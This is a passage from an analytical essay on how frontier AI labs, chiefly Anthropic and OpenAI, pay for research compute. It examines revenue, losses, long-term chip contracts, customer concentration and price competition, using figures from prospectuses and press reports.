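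In the funding equations, *s* is the share of revenue left for research compute. For Anthropic it was about −81% in the first half of 2025, when sales did not cover the cost of staff and serving, and about 32% a year later. Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold in that year while its research compute rose about fivefold, so its spending did not follow the one-for-one rule in Cunningham and colleagues' model. The new revenue mostly replaced investors' money and added less to research than that rule implies.

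### Revenue per dollar of compute

Revenue per dollar of compute is a lab's revenue divided by its spending on chips, both for serving customers and for training models. Anthropic earned $0.40 per dollar of compute in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Its revenue and compute bills imply about $0.70 in the last quarter of 2025 and $1.40 in the first quarter of 2026, so most of the increase came in the first half of 2026.

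Cheaper serving explains some of the rise in revenue per dollar of compute, since serving costs rose only 2.3-fold while revenue rose 14-fold. Timing explains much of the rest. Anthropic orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its compute bill for early 2026 was largely fixed before sales surged. Anthropic also reports that it has always had more demand than it could serve, so the high ratio of revenue to compute spending is partly a result of shortage. More chips would have increased both sales and costs.

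That happened in the third quarter, when Anthropic's compute bill rose about 78% from the previous quarter and its revenue rose 47%. Revenue growth of 47% a quarter is about 4.6-fold a year, more than the 3.8-fold growth in the compute bill assumed in the previous section's illustration. But the actual bill grew even faster, so revenue per dollar of compute fell to $1.72. Short-term contracts made up half of the quarter's compute spending.

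Observers differ on why sales slowed. Mowshowitz blames a run of models that users disliked, strong competition from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and perhaps a summer lull. Understanding AI suggests that demand for Anthropic's coding tools may be nearing saturation. Anthropic estimates that price cuts also lowered third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Saturation is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that demand still exceeds its compute, but revenue lagged well behind compute in the quarter when Anthropic rented $5 billion of extra capacity. That lag is unsurprising if most of the new chips went to research, but if most went to customers, the slowdown looks more like a demand problem.

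In the third quarter, a faster-growing compute bill pushed Anthropic back into a loss after its one profitable quarter. The company expects to use more short-term compute in the near term. Tom's Hardware also reports Anthropic's warning that margins may shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue it will support.

### OpenAI's accounts for 2025

OpenAI was a much larger business than Anthropic in 2025, with revenue of $13.07 billion. Its costs were about $34 billion. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, lists the main lines of the leaked statements for two years:

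| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue (mostly serving) | −2.65 | −7.50 |
| Sales and marketing | −1.11 | −5.73 |
| **Left for research and everything else** | **−0.06** | **−0.16** |
| Research and development | −7.81 | −19.18 |
| Operating result | −8.78 | −20.92 |

OpenAI's revenue grew 3.5-fold in a year, but selling costs used up the increase and left nothing for research. Marketing costs alone rose fivefold. OpenAI has more than 900 million weekly users but only about 50 million subscribers, and free conversations use chip time without bringing in fees. Investors therefore paid for all $19.18 billion of research and development in 2025. That total includes staff as well as compute, but $10.59 billion of it went to Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of computing power that year.

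Press reports often put OpenAI's "underlying" loss for 2025 at about $8 billion. Infobae's *OpenAI cerró 2025 con ingresos de USD 13.000 millones* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, explains that this figure excludes the cost of the company's reorganisation, pay in shares and computing credits from Microsoft. The figure is useful for judging how fast OpenAI uses cash. For the question of who paid for research, the operating loss of $20.92 billion is the better measure because it includes the credits. Microsoft is an investor in OpenAI, so the chip time it grants is outside capital, just as cash would be.

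The sources agree on revenue and on the operating loss, but the net loss is less certain. Republic World's *Leaked OpenAI Financials Reveal $34 Billion Spend and Massive Annual Losses* (2026) gives $38.53 billion, close to Zitron's figure, while Cape Fear Advisors gives $60.4 billion. In both versions, most of the difference between the operating loss and the net loss again comes from revaluing investors' claims as the company's value rose.

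In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic relied on customers to a similar degree, with revenue covering 38% of OpenAI's operating costs and 36% of Anthropic's. OpenAI's revenue leaves out most of what customers spend through Microsoft's cloud, because OpenAI receives about 20 cents of each dollar, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. In 2026, Anthropic shifted from relying mainly on investors to relying mainly on customers, but OpenAI has published no accounts for that year.

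The only revenue figures for OpenAI in late 2026 are therefore run rates. Figures from You and Bye imply about $40 billion a year for August, three times the level a year earlier. Run rates don't measure costs, however, and OpenAI may have spent the increase on free users, research or both. For Anthropic, Sacra estimates a run rate of $80 billion at the end of October, while Anthropic's actual third-quarter revenue corresponds to $68 billion a year.

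OpenAI's plans assumed years of further support from investors. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025), OpenAI expected to lose $47 billion in 2028 on revenue of at least $100 billion. On those numbers, customers would cover about 68% of costs that year. The article also reports that OpenAI did not expect to make a profit until 2030, when revenue would reach $200 billion.

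These forecasts date from November 2025, and Anthropic's forecasts in the same report were far too low. Anthropic expected to sell about $15 billion in all of 2026 but sold $33 billion in nine months. It hoped to keep 77% of revenue after server costs by 2028 but kept 85% in the first half of 2026. OpenAI could also beat its plan, or it could fall short if rivals force prices down. A lab's forecast for two or three years ahead is weak evidence about who will be paying it by then.

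Some of the labs' customers are also their investors. About 9% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue came from two investors, $867 million from SoftBank and $303 million from Microsoft. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic computing power and resell its models, and Amazon and Google are among its largest backers. Critics call such arrangements circular deals, since the same company can invest in a lab and get the money back as payment for chips. Where that happens, the accounts show outside investment and spending on compute, but the lab is partly spending its supplier's money. Most of Anthropic's revenue doesn't come from such arrangements, however. A business that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud pays from its own budget, even though Amazon sends the bill.

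### Research without the sales

Accounts show who paid for a lab's research, but not whether the lab would have done it without customers. Anthropic's spending history supports more than one answer.

In 2023 Anthropic's revenue was $41 million and its operating loss $551 million, so customers covered roughly 7% of its costs. In 2024 revenue was $386 million and the loss about $3 billion, so customers covered roughly 11%. Anthropic kept building better models throughout. A lab can therefore run frontier research for years without meaningful sales, at least while its annual costs are a few billion dollars.

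The bill has since grown tenfold. Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2026 were about $17 billion. At that rate, the $131.7 billion it held at the end of June would cover almost four years of costs with no revenue, though it has signed contracts that will raise its costs far above that rate. Anthropic probably would not have had that money without the sales. Investors put in $30 billion in February and $65 billion in May, and between the rounds the company's valuation rose two and a half times while its quarterly revenue more than doubled. The accounts would look the same whether investors were paying for the sales, for the models that produced them or for expectations that sales only partly shaped.

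Anthropic orders compute 12 to 18 months ahead, which complicates the accounting further. It ordered the chips it used in early 2026 between mid-2024 and mid-2025, when customers were paying for little or none of its research. Investors' money let it place those orders, and customers' money arrived in time to pay for them. Had customers come a year later, Anthropic would have used the same chips but reported a far larger loss, and its research would have suffered from limits on the compute it could order for 2027.

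In the short run, serving customers may even have slowed research. Anthropic was short of compute, so chips serving customers were unavailable for experiments. If it had served no paying or free users in the first half of 2026 and used those chips for research, it could have had about 50% more research compute. It would also have lost $16.3 billion in revenue, almost three times what the research compute cost.

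## Paying for compute years before the customers arrive

Revenue from customers paid for most of Anthropic's research in the first half of 2026, partly because sales grew faster than the supply of chips the company had ordered a year or more earlier. Since then, Anthropic has signed contracts for far more compute than its current sales could pay for.

### What a lab signs

A data centre takes a year or two to build or reserve, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. The lab usually signs the contract before the data centre is built. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explained that cloud companies need loans to build and lenders want to see a customer, so the cloud company uses the lab's signed commitment to borrow. Lenders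 would put little value on a commitment that the lab could drop whenever sales slowed, so most of these contracts oblige the lab to pay for a minimum amount, whether or not it uses the chips.

The table lists Anthropic's five largest deals by stated amount, using figures Tom's Hardware collected from the October prospectus. The yearly cost is the total divided by the contract length, except for SpaceXAI, a SpaceX subsidiary, where it is twelve times the monthly rate at full delivery.

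| Supplier | Total ($ billion) | Term | Cost per year ($ billion) | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about 161.2 | Five-year leases | 32 | Only on default |
| SpaceXAI | up to 120.5 | Into 2029 | 37 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google | at least 114.5 | To July 2033 | 16 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon | at least 110 | To April 2036 | 11 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
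| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | To May 2033 | 7 | Only if Microsoft breaches it or fails to deliver |

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use, according to The Indian Express (2026). Some large customers have agreed to spend a minimum amount, but others can cut back whenever they like. Anthropic's income can therefore change within weeks, even though its costs are fixed for years ahead.

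### Why the published totals differ

Newspaper estimates of Anthropic's compute commitments ranged from $518 billion to $901 billion within six weeks. Some of the increase comes from new contracts and some from a change in what the total includes.

| Date in 2026 | Total ($ billion) | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | 518 | Six partners named in a confidential draft |
| 26 October | 637 | Seven deals with stated amounts in the public prospectus |
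| 26 October | 782–807 | The same seven, plus AMD and Google-designed chips for 2028–2031 |
| 2 November | 895.4 | Anthropic's own total of purchases and leases |
| 10 November | 900.9 | Anthropic's own total, updated |

The lowest figure comes from a Reuters report published by CNA, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. About 80% of that sum was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The rest consisted of a largely cancellable deal with Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, and a supply agreement with the chipmaker AMD with no fixed dollar amount.

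By late October the SpaceXAI deal had grown by $36 billion, Microsoft's minimum by $13.5 billion and Google's by $3.4 billion. The public prospectus also listed $85.9 billion in deals with two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. The total without AMD was then $637 billion. Adding $20 billion for AMD and $125–150 billion for Google's TPUs (its own AI chips), due between 2028 and 2031, gives up to $807 billion, the upper limit reported by the New York Times.

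Anthropic left its own total blank in October and filled it in a week later. The Tech Portal reports a total of $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the 10 November update raised those figures to $900.9 billion and $70.7 billion. Anthropic's total runs to 2045, but the named deals end by 2036, so it must include longer contracts that Anthropic has not described individually. The extra $90 billion or so is therefore not necessarily new spending since October.

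The yearly amounts matter more than these totals in judging whether Anthropic can pay. The $70.7 billion due by September 2027 is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion.

### Amodei's planning problem

When Amodei gave his February interview, Anthropic's run rate was about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year. At that pace it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. To be ready, Anthropic would have had to order $1 trillion of compute a year, or $5 trillion over a five-year contract. If revenue then reached only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt".

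A delay would be much worse than a 20% miss. If the same growth came a year late, Anthropic would have $100 billion of revenue and a $1 trillion bill. The $900 billion gap is most of what the company was worth at its listing price in November, about $1.1 trillion.

Amodei doubts customer demand more than the technology. He has a hunch that AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a data center" are one or two years away, but he thinks the trillions in revenue could follow one, two or possibly five years later. Because adoption may lag, he orders only enough compute for revenue in the hundreds of billions. Such a decision by a lab's chief executive is unusually direct evidence that slow diffusion limits research. But he was defending Anthropic's relative caution, so he had a reason to stress the danger of buying too much.

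His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel (no relation to Dylan), objected that a lab with such systems could use them for AI research instead of waiting for customers. Amodei replied that the extra compute adds too little. In his example, a lab with a $100 billion compute budget spends half of it on training. Raising that share to 70% makes the training budget 1.4 times as large. By the capability equation given earlier, this would add about two ECI points, or less than two months of progress at the recent pace. The reply is strong if compute matters mainly through the size of training runs, but weaker if extra experiments or extra AI researchers also speed up the discovery of better methods, which is what Patel had in mind.

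Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth and soon found that it had bought too little compute. In May 2026, Amodei said that revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of about eightyfold in the first quarter, which means they roughly tripled in three months. Growth then slowed, and third-quarter revenue was about 12 times its level a year earlier, not far above the plan. A lab can therefore be short of compute for months even if its forecast for the year is nearly right.

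The shortage led Anthropic to buy short-term compute. Dylan Patel puts the ordinary price of compute at $10–15 million a year per megawatt of capacity, and says that SpaceX has been charging $25–40 million. A lab that orders too little pays two or three times the usual price for the extra compute it needs and probably loses some customers to rivals, but one that orders far too much can go bankrupt. A careful lab will therefore order less compute than it would if it were sure of its sales.

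### A stress test

Tom's Hardware estimates that the five deals in the table will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on compute and nearly broke even. For $103 billion to be the same share of revenue, the company would need to bring in about $187 billion a year, roughly 2.8 times its third-quarter rate.

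Revenue could reach that level fairly soon if growth continues. At the third quarter's growth of 47%, it would take under nine months. It would take 11 months if revenue tripled each year, as AI companies' revenue has on average, and about a year and a half if revenue only doubled each year. The $70.7 billion due by September 2027 is easier to meet. Anthropic would need quarterly growth of about 27% to keep that bill at 55% of revenue.

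The next table shows Anthropic's yearly operating result at three levels of revenue, assuming that all five deals are fully delivered and that costs other than compute stay at 49% of revenue, as in the first half of 2026.

| Yearly revenue ($ billion) | Result with all five deals | Result after ending the SpaceXAI deal |
|---|---|---|
| 68 (no growth) | −69 | −31 |
| 136 (doubled) | −34 | +3 |
| 187 (2.8 times) | −8 | +29 |

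If sales stopped growing, Anthropic would lose about as much in a year as it took in. But it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and before its listing it expected to raise another $84.6 billion after fees, based on a lower share price than it eventually got. Together those sums would cover three years of the worst case in the table, or about seven if Anthropic dropped SpaceXAI.

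The test leaves out several costs, including interest on the Broadcom leases, the deals with Nscale, Lambda and AMD, and the further TPUs due from 2028. So seven years is too generous, and three may be as well. The right-hand column also looks better than it should, because without SpaceXAI's chips Anthropic might not have the capacity to serve $187 billion of sales.

### If sales fall short

Ending the SpaceXAI contract would save money fastest. It accounts for more than a third of the yearly cost of the five deals, and Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. SpaceXAI can leave on the same terms, so if demand for chips stayed strong, it could take the capacity away just when Anthropic needed it.

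Anthropic might also find other users for chips it doesn't need, if its contracts allow that. Prices for used capacity have held up so far. Oracle said in September that customers had taken chips coming up for renewal at prices 20% higher than before, even though most of the chips were at least four years old, according to Exame's *Microsoft encerra gradualmente acordo de nuvem para IA com Oracle* (2026). But much of Anthropic's firm commitment is for TPUs, which fewer companies can use, so Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA considers them harder to re-lease than Nvidia's chips. If AI sales disappointed across the industry, other labs would also be trying to get rid of capacity at the same time.

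Debt could cover part of the gap. Under a March 2026 deal, Anthropic may pay for some of its Broadcom leases by issuing up to $42 billion in convertible notes, as UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* reports, citing Fortune. The interest rate is 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue conditions. The holder may then also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. In a separate $63 billion financing for chips that Anthropic will lease, Broadcom has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic fails to pay. That makes the money easier to raise but leaves Anthropic's obligation in place.

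Once a lab owes the money for its chips, cutting research saves less than one might expect, because idling the chips avoids only some running costs. If customers use fewer chips than planned, the lab can use the rest for research. Amodei says that a lab that overestimates demand is unprofitable but has "all the compute for research in the world".

A year of disappointing sales would therefore harm research only after a delay. The lab would lose money but keep its chips, and for a year or so it might have more compute for research than it planned and run more experiments. Then it would order fewer chips, or none, and its researchers would feel the effect 12 to 18 months later. Over three or four years, slow sales would leave the lab with less research compute than it planned, unless investors kept paying.

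### Plans and contracts that changed

OpenAI once spoke of more than $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments over the coming years. By February 2026 it was telling investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030, according to Fortune (2026). The cut may be smaller than it appears, since the earlier figure had no firm end date and may have covered more years.

Spending $600 billion over five years averages about $120 billion a year. AI Central's *Race to a Trillion* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that documents OpenAI showed investors before its spring funding round projected a similar $121 billion of compute spending in 2028, and a loss of $85 billion that year. OpenAI had lowered its headline commitment but still expected to rely heavily on investors in 2028.

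Some of the data centres meant for OpenAI are running late. Oracle has a $300 billion contract to supply OpenAI, and Exame's *Oracle adia projetos para OpenAI e puxa queda das 'techs'* (2025) cites a December 2025 Bloomberg report that Oracle had moved the completion of some sites from 2027 to 2028, mainly for lack of workers and materials. In September 2026 Oracle sent a force majeure notice, which invokes events outside a company's control, to the developer of a 2.45-gigawatt campus in New Mexico that is part of Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme with Oracle and SoftBank. The Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project* says that Oracle wanted the option to delay rent by up to three years if the site lacked power. Oracle would still owe rent for the full lease term, and it described such notices as common in large projects.

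Bloomberg reported in November that Microsoft had declined to renew a deal to rent AI computing from Oracle because the older Nvidia chips no longer met its needs (carried by The Indian Express in *Microsoft is winding down Oracle deal to rent AI cloud capacity*). Microsoft waited for the contract to run out, which suggests that such contracts are hard to leave early.

None of these changes involved a lab giving up compute because customers had failed to appear. The Oracle cases involved construction and power problems, which delay a lab's chips as well as its payments. Compute was scarce in 2026, so that year provides little evidence of how suppliers would behave in a slump.

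### Researchers and customers on the same chips

Strong sales can also slow research, since customers and researchers share one pool of chips. In Amodei's account, the lab decides how much compute to buy, and then demand largely determines how much is left for research. If customers want more than the lab expected, "research gets squeezed" and profits rise.

Anthropic's accounts don't show research getting a smaller share of compute spending over the past year, although its sales surged in the way Amodei describes. Tom's Hardware estimates that the share that went to research and internal use rose from at least 52% in the first half of 2025 to at least 66% a year later. More efficient serving probably explains part of the increase. Anthropic also left some demand unmet, so it seems to have rationed compute for its customers as well as its researchers.

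Dylan Patel thinks the labs are now deliberately moving compute toward research. He put the usual split at about 60% for research and training and 40% for customers, and in August 2026 he argued that the customers' share had fallen over the previous three months. He reasoned that Anthropic's new chips must have gone mostly to research, because the company kept adding compute while its revenue grew more slowly. But weaker demand would produce the same pattern.

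His own figures show why a lab might hold back. He says Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million a year per megawatt, so a megawatt serving customers can bring in $35–40 million more than its $10–15 million cost. That would rent another two to four megawatts at ordinary prices. A lab that gives up one megawatt of research today could have several more in a year or two, when the next data centres open. If it can't wait, the same money buys only about one megawatt at SpaceX's prices.

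Investors may object if a lab takes many chips away from customers. Dwarkesh Patel imagined a lab with 20 gigawatts that raised the share used for training from 60% to 70%. If each gigawatt could earn $100 billion a year, the shift would cost $200 billion in annual sales. Dylan Patel still expects the labs to choose research, and says the only reason to serve so many customers is to pay for a larger training fleet. Amodei says a lab can't use all its compute for training, because without revenue it could not raise money or sign the compute deals for the following year.

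## How few customers are enough

The funding argument ties a lab's sales to how fast AI spreads, but a lab can need a great deal of revenue without needing many customers. Anthropic's prospectus provides a way to test the argument, because the company reported how many customers it has at each level of spending.

### Who pays Anthropic

Five customers accounted for about 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none accounted for more than 10%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. In the year to September, about 250 customers spent $10 million or more, over 1,900 spent at least $1 million and over 11,900 spent at least $100,000. Sacra reports that this last group brought in $26.1 billion, or 74% of the year's revenue. About 40 million smaller customers brought in the rest.

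Anthropic's figures don't give the shares of the groups in between, but we can calculate minimums from them. About 10,000 customers spent between $100,000 and $1 million each, so their total was less than $10 billion. The 1,900 customers above them must have spent more than $16 billion. We can also calculate a minimum for the 250 largest, since the top five spent about $8.3 billion in nine months and the other 245 spent at least $10 million each.

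| Yearly spending | Number of customers | Share of revenue, year to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The five largest | 5 | About 25% (first nine months of 2026) |
| $10 million or more | About 250 | At least 30% |
| $1 million or more | 1,900 | At least 46% |
| $100,000 or more | 11,900 | 74% |
| Less than $100,000 | About 40 million | 26% |

Over the same twelve months, Anthropic spent about $21.8 billion on compute for research and serving customers combined. The 11,900 larger customers alone paid more than that, although their payments also had to cover partner fees and staff. The other 40 million paid about $230 each, roughly the price of a year's basic subscription.

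Anthropic is becoming less dependent on its largest customers. The Indian Express reported in September that two customers had supplied a quarter of its 2025 revenue. Customers outside the top five brought in 64% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and 79% in the third. Over the same period, the top five roughly doubled their quarterly spending, from $1.7 billion to $3.6 billion, while other customers more than quadrupled theirs, from $3 billion to $13.4 billion.

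Anthropic has not named the five customers, as Muppidi and Hirsch note, so the 25% is harder to interpret. If some are software companies that build Claude into their own products, one customer could be serving thousands of businesses with it.

Some of the revenue may not reflect adoption. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $2 billion, came from customers who broke its rules. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that some outside experts think much of this was distillation, in which a rival queries a model a huge number of times and trains its own model on the answers.

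### Why revenue can outrun adoption

In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of firms that said they use AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that pace, the share would grow by about a third in a year, whereas Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times its level a year earlier.

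Both can be true because the Census Bureau counts the firms that use AI, while Anthropic measures revenue. A bank with 20 programmers using Claude in 2025 and 2,000 in 2026 counts as one AI-using firm in both years, though its bill might have grown a hundredfold.

Net revenue retention measures this kind of growth by comparing what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier, including customers who have since cut back or left. Anthropic's was about 900% in September 2026, so for every $100 the group had spent a year earlier, it was now spending about $900. In June, before the accounts were public, PitchBook (2026) had estimated 140%, with an upper bound of 170%.

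Retention also shows roughly how much growth came from new customers. Anthropic's yearly revenue rose about 13-fold, so for every $100 it took in a year earlier, it later took in about $1,300. If the old customers paid $900 of that, they supplied about 70% of revenue and new customers supplied the rest. This split is approximate because Anthropic may calculate retention over a different period.

The number of Anthropic customers spending $100,000 or more rose from 950 to 11,900. Much of that increase could come from existing customers spending more. For example, a customer whose bill rose ninefold from $20,000 to $180,000 would join the group.

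Anthropic also took business from its rivals, which doesn't require new adopters either. In April 2026 it passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, as measured by the payments company Ramp, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

Growth from existing customers cannot continue at this rate for long. A second year of 900% retention would take Anthropic's revenue from about $35 billion to $318 billion without any new customers. The technology analyst Ben Bajarin, whom Fried quotes, puts yearly spending on enterprise software outside China at almost $1.5 trillion, so Anthropic's revenue would equal about a fifth of that spending. After a third year at the same rate, it would be nearly twice that spending.

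Anthropic's growth has already slowed. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) reports a calculation by the former analyst Henry Blodget that the company's monthly revenue growth fell from 88% in February 2026 to 4% in September. At 4% a month, revenue would rise 1.6-fold in a year, far below the 3.8-fold growth in research costs assumed in the earlier illustration. One month is weak evidence of a trend, however, and Sacra's estimates of the run rate imply growth of about 7% a month between July and October.

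### How much of the revenue is coding

The best available figure covers one product, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. It was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September 2025, when Anthropic (2025) said its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. By February 2026, according to Futurum Group, its annual run rate had passed $2.5 billion, about 18% of the company's $14 billion.

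Coding's share was almost certainly higher than 18%, since that figure excludes programmers who use Claude through another company's coding tool or through software their employer built on Anthropic's models. It also dates from the start of a surge that The Irish Times attributes to Claude Code. Hindustan Times credits much of the growth to businesses using Claude to write software and handle office work, but doesn't say how much came from each.

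Large customers are using more of Anthropic's products. More than half of those spending $100,000 or more used both its developer platform and at least one of its applications in the third quarter of 2026, up from around 30% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. This is weak evidence that they are moving beyond coding, since a programming team could use both the platform and Claude Code.

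If coding pays for much of a lab's research, the lab may depend much more on one profession than on the economy as a whole. *The Irish Times* says Anthropic and its rivals are still looking for ways into a much bigger market beyond coding.

### Could software developers pay for it alone?

Suppose a lab spends $100 billion a year on compute, close to the $103 billion average for Anthropic's five largest deals. If compute is 55% of revenue, the ratio at which Anthropic nearly broke even, the lab would need about $182 billion in annual revenue.

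The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.7 million software developers in the United States in 2024, with median pay of about $133,000. Worldwide numbers are less certain, with estimates ranging from roughly 20 million to more than 35 million professional developers. For illustration, the table uses round numbers of 30 million developers earning $50,000 on average, and 10 million in high-wage countries earning $100,000.

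| Who pays | Pay per developer | Spending per developer to cover the $100 billion compute bill | Share of pay | Spending per developer to reach $182 billion of revenue | Share of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (1.7 million) | $133,000 | $58,800 | 44% | $107,000 | 80% |
| High-wage countries (10 million) | $100,000 | $10,000 | 10% | $18,200 | 18% |
| Whole world (30 million) | $50,000 | $3,300 | 7% | $6,100 | 12% |

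American developers alone could not plausibly provide enough revenue. Across all high-wage countries, the lab would need about $18,000 a year per developer, which is possible but far more than companies usually spend on a programmer's software. Anthropic's most expensive individual plan costs $200 a month, or $2,400 a year. If all 10 million developers bought it, the lab would collect $24 billion a year.

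Most of the money would therefore have to come from customers who pay by use. Anthropic charges $20 per million tokens of output from its Opus 5.5 model. Tokens are the small units of text that a model reads and writes. At that price, $18,200 a year buys about 3.6 million tokens of output per working day, or somewhat less after paying for input. Nobody can read that much, so employers would spend such sums only if they let AI agents do long stretches of work with little supervision.

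Employers would also need to benefit from what they buy. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). If a 30% rise in releases is worth 30% of a developer's pay, the gain across high-wage countries is $300 billion a year. One lab could in principle collect $182 billion of that, leaving employers with about 40% of the benefit. Two labs that each needed that much revenue would together need $364 billion, more than the entire gain.

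Judging by the downloads, even $300 billion may be too high. If users don't want the extra software, a company gains little from releasing more of it. Companies could also save money by having fewer developers do the same work, which would bring the ceiling closer to the $1 trillion payroll in high-wage countries. That market is large enough for several labs, but reaching it would require employers to reorganise software teams, the kind of slow change that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

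Labs could earn more from programming than programmers are now paid, because cheaper programming might lead firms to commission software they would never have paid a person to write. Some of that software might sell. But a lab relying on this would again be waiting for customers outside the software industry.

Some companies already object to the cost. Matt Rogers, chief executive of the appliance maker Mill, told Axios that the risk of firms switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". He said some open models, which anyone can download and run, were as good without the price tag.

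### When rivals sell something similar

Even a lab with many paying customers may have little money for research if competition pushes its prices toward the cost of running its models. If prices fell to that cost, the share of revenue left for research compute (*s* in the funding equations) would be zero.

According to Morningstar data in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, the price of AI text processing has fallen 97% since the end of 2024. Anthropic cut prices for its Opus models by 20% in September 2026, after OpenAI cut its own prices fivefold in July. The Chinese company Moonshot offers its Kimi K3.1 Pro model at half the price of Opus 5.5.

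Malik Ahmed Khan, a Morningstar analyst, replies that even a 90% price cut would not shrink total spending on AI if usage keeps growing at its current pace. He may be right about spending, but that doesn't determine how much the labs would have left for research. The next table starts from $100 of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 and shows what would remain after a price cut, assuming the cost of serving each request stays the same and partner fees and marketing rise and fall with revenue.

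| | Prices in early 2026 | Half price, same usage | Half price, double usage | 90% price cut, ten times the usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Serving customers | −15 | −15 | −30 | −150 |
| Partner fees and marketing | −20 | −10 | −20 | −20 |
| **Left for research and everything else** | **65** | **25** | **50** | **−70** |

If a lab halves its price and usage doubles, revenue stays the same, but the lab has almost a quarter less left for research, staff and everything else. If it cuts the price by 90% and usage grows tenfold, revenue again stays the same, but the lab would make a large loss at its current cost per request. That cost would have to fall by nearly half for the lab to have anything left, and by 90% to restore the original $65 left after serving costs.

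At this scale, price competition slows the funding loop but does not threaten it, because serving costs have so far fallen fast enough to offset lower prices. Anthropic spent 88% of its revenue on serving paying customers in the first half of 2025 and 15% a year later, even as market prices fell sharply. Its third-quarter revenue grew 47% from the previous quarter and would have grown 52% without its own price cuts.

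There is a more pessimistic argument that labs may never profit much from very capable AI, however valuable it becomes to everyone else. Its steps are:

1. The leading labs can buy much the same chips and train on much the same data.
2. Once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, each lab's systems will find roughly the same best methods.
3. The labs will then sell nearly identical products.
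4. Buyers of identical products choose the cheapest, so prices fall to the cost of running the models.

On this argument, a lab would end up like an electricity company, selling something every business needs at a thin margin. Investors who expected that outcome would have little reason to fund its research.

The conclusion is sound if the products converge, but there are several reasons to doubt that they will, or that prices would follow. One is that customers pay for a lead of even a few months. More than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. The best open models trail closed ones by only about four months, according to Epoch AI research cited by Yeni Şafak, but Anthropic still gets the more valuable work. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April,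 yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending.

A lab that must replace its best-selling models every six months has to keep paying for research just to maintain its sales. If technical progress slowed, rivals would have time to catch up, and the leading lab would no longer be able to charge high prices just as further research was producing smaller gains.

A chip shortage also keeps prices up. If a lab has more demand than it can serve, it can charge more than its running costs, because rivals don't have the spare capacity to undercut it. This lasts only as long as the shortage, and suppliers can take much of the benefit by charging more for compute.

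A lab might also stop relying on selling access to its models and instead use the models to compete in other industries, where it could keep more of the value. Anthropic has begun to do this with specialised products and has lost some business as a result. Sacra cites a November 2026 Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, had moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic's Claude for Legal entered its market. Competing with customers gives them a reason to leave, and they can do so easily when rivals' models are similar.

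For the next few years, the replies seem stronger than the argument. Anthropic's margin rose while prices fell, which is hard to explain if its models were already interchangeable with cheaper ones. The argument is more serious as a claim about the long run, after AI systems have taken over most of AI research. That claim can't be tested with any company's current accounts.

### Whether adoption is already broad

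A defender of the funding argument can instead use the same customer list to argue that AI may already have spread widely, measured by economic value, and that Anthropic's revenue is a result of that spread. More than half of the Fortune 500 and more than 30% of the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest companies, each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September. These firms make up a far larger share of the economy than of the total number of businesses, which a survey misses if it gives a corner shop the same weight as a global bank.

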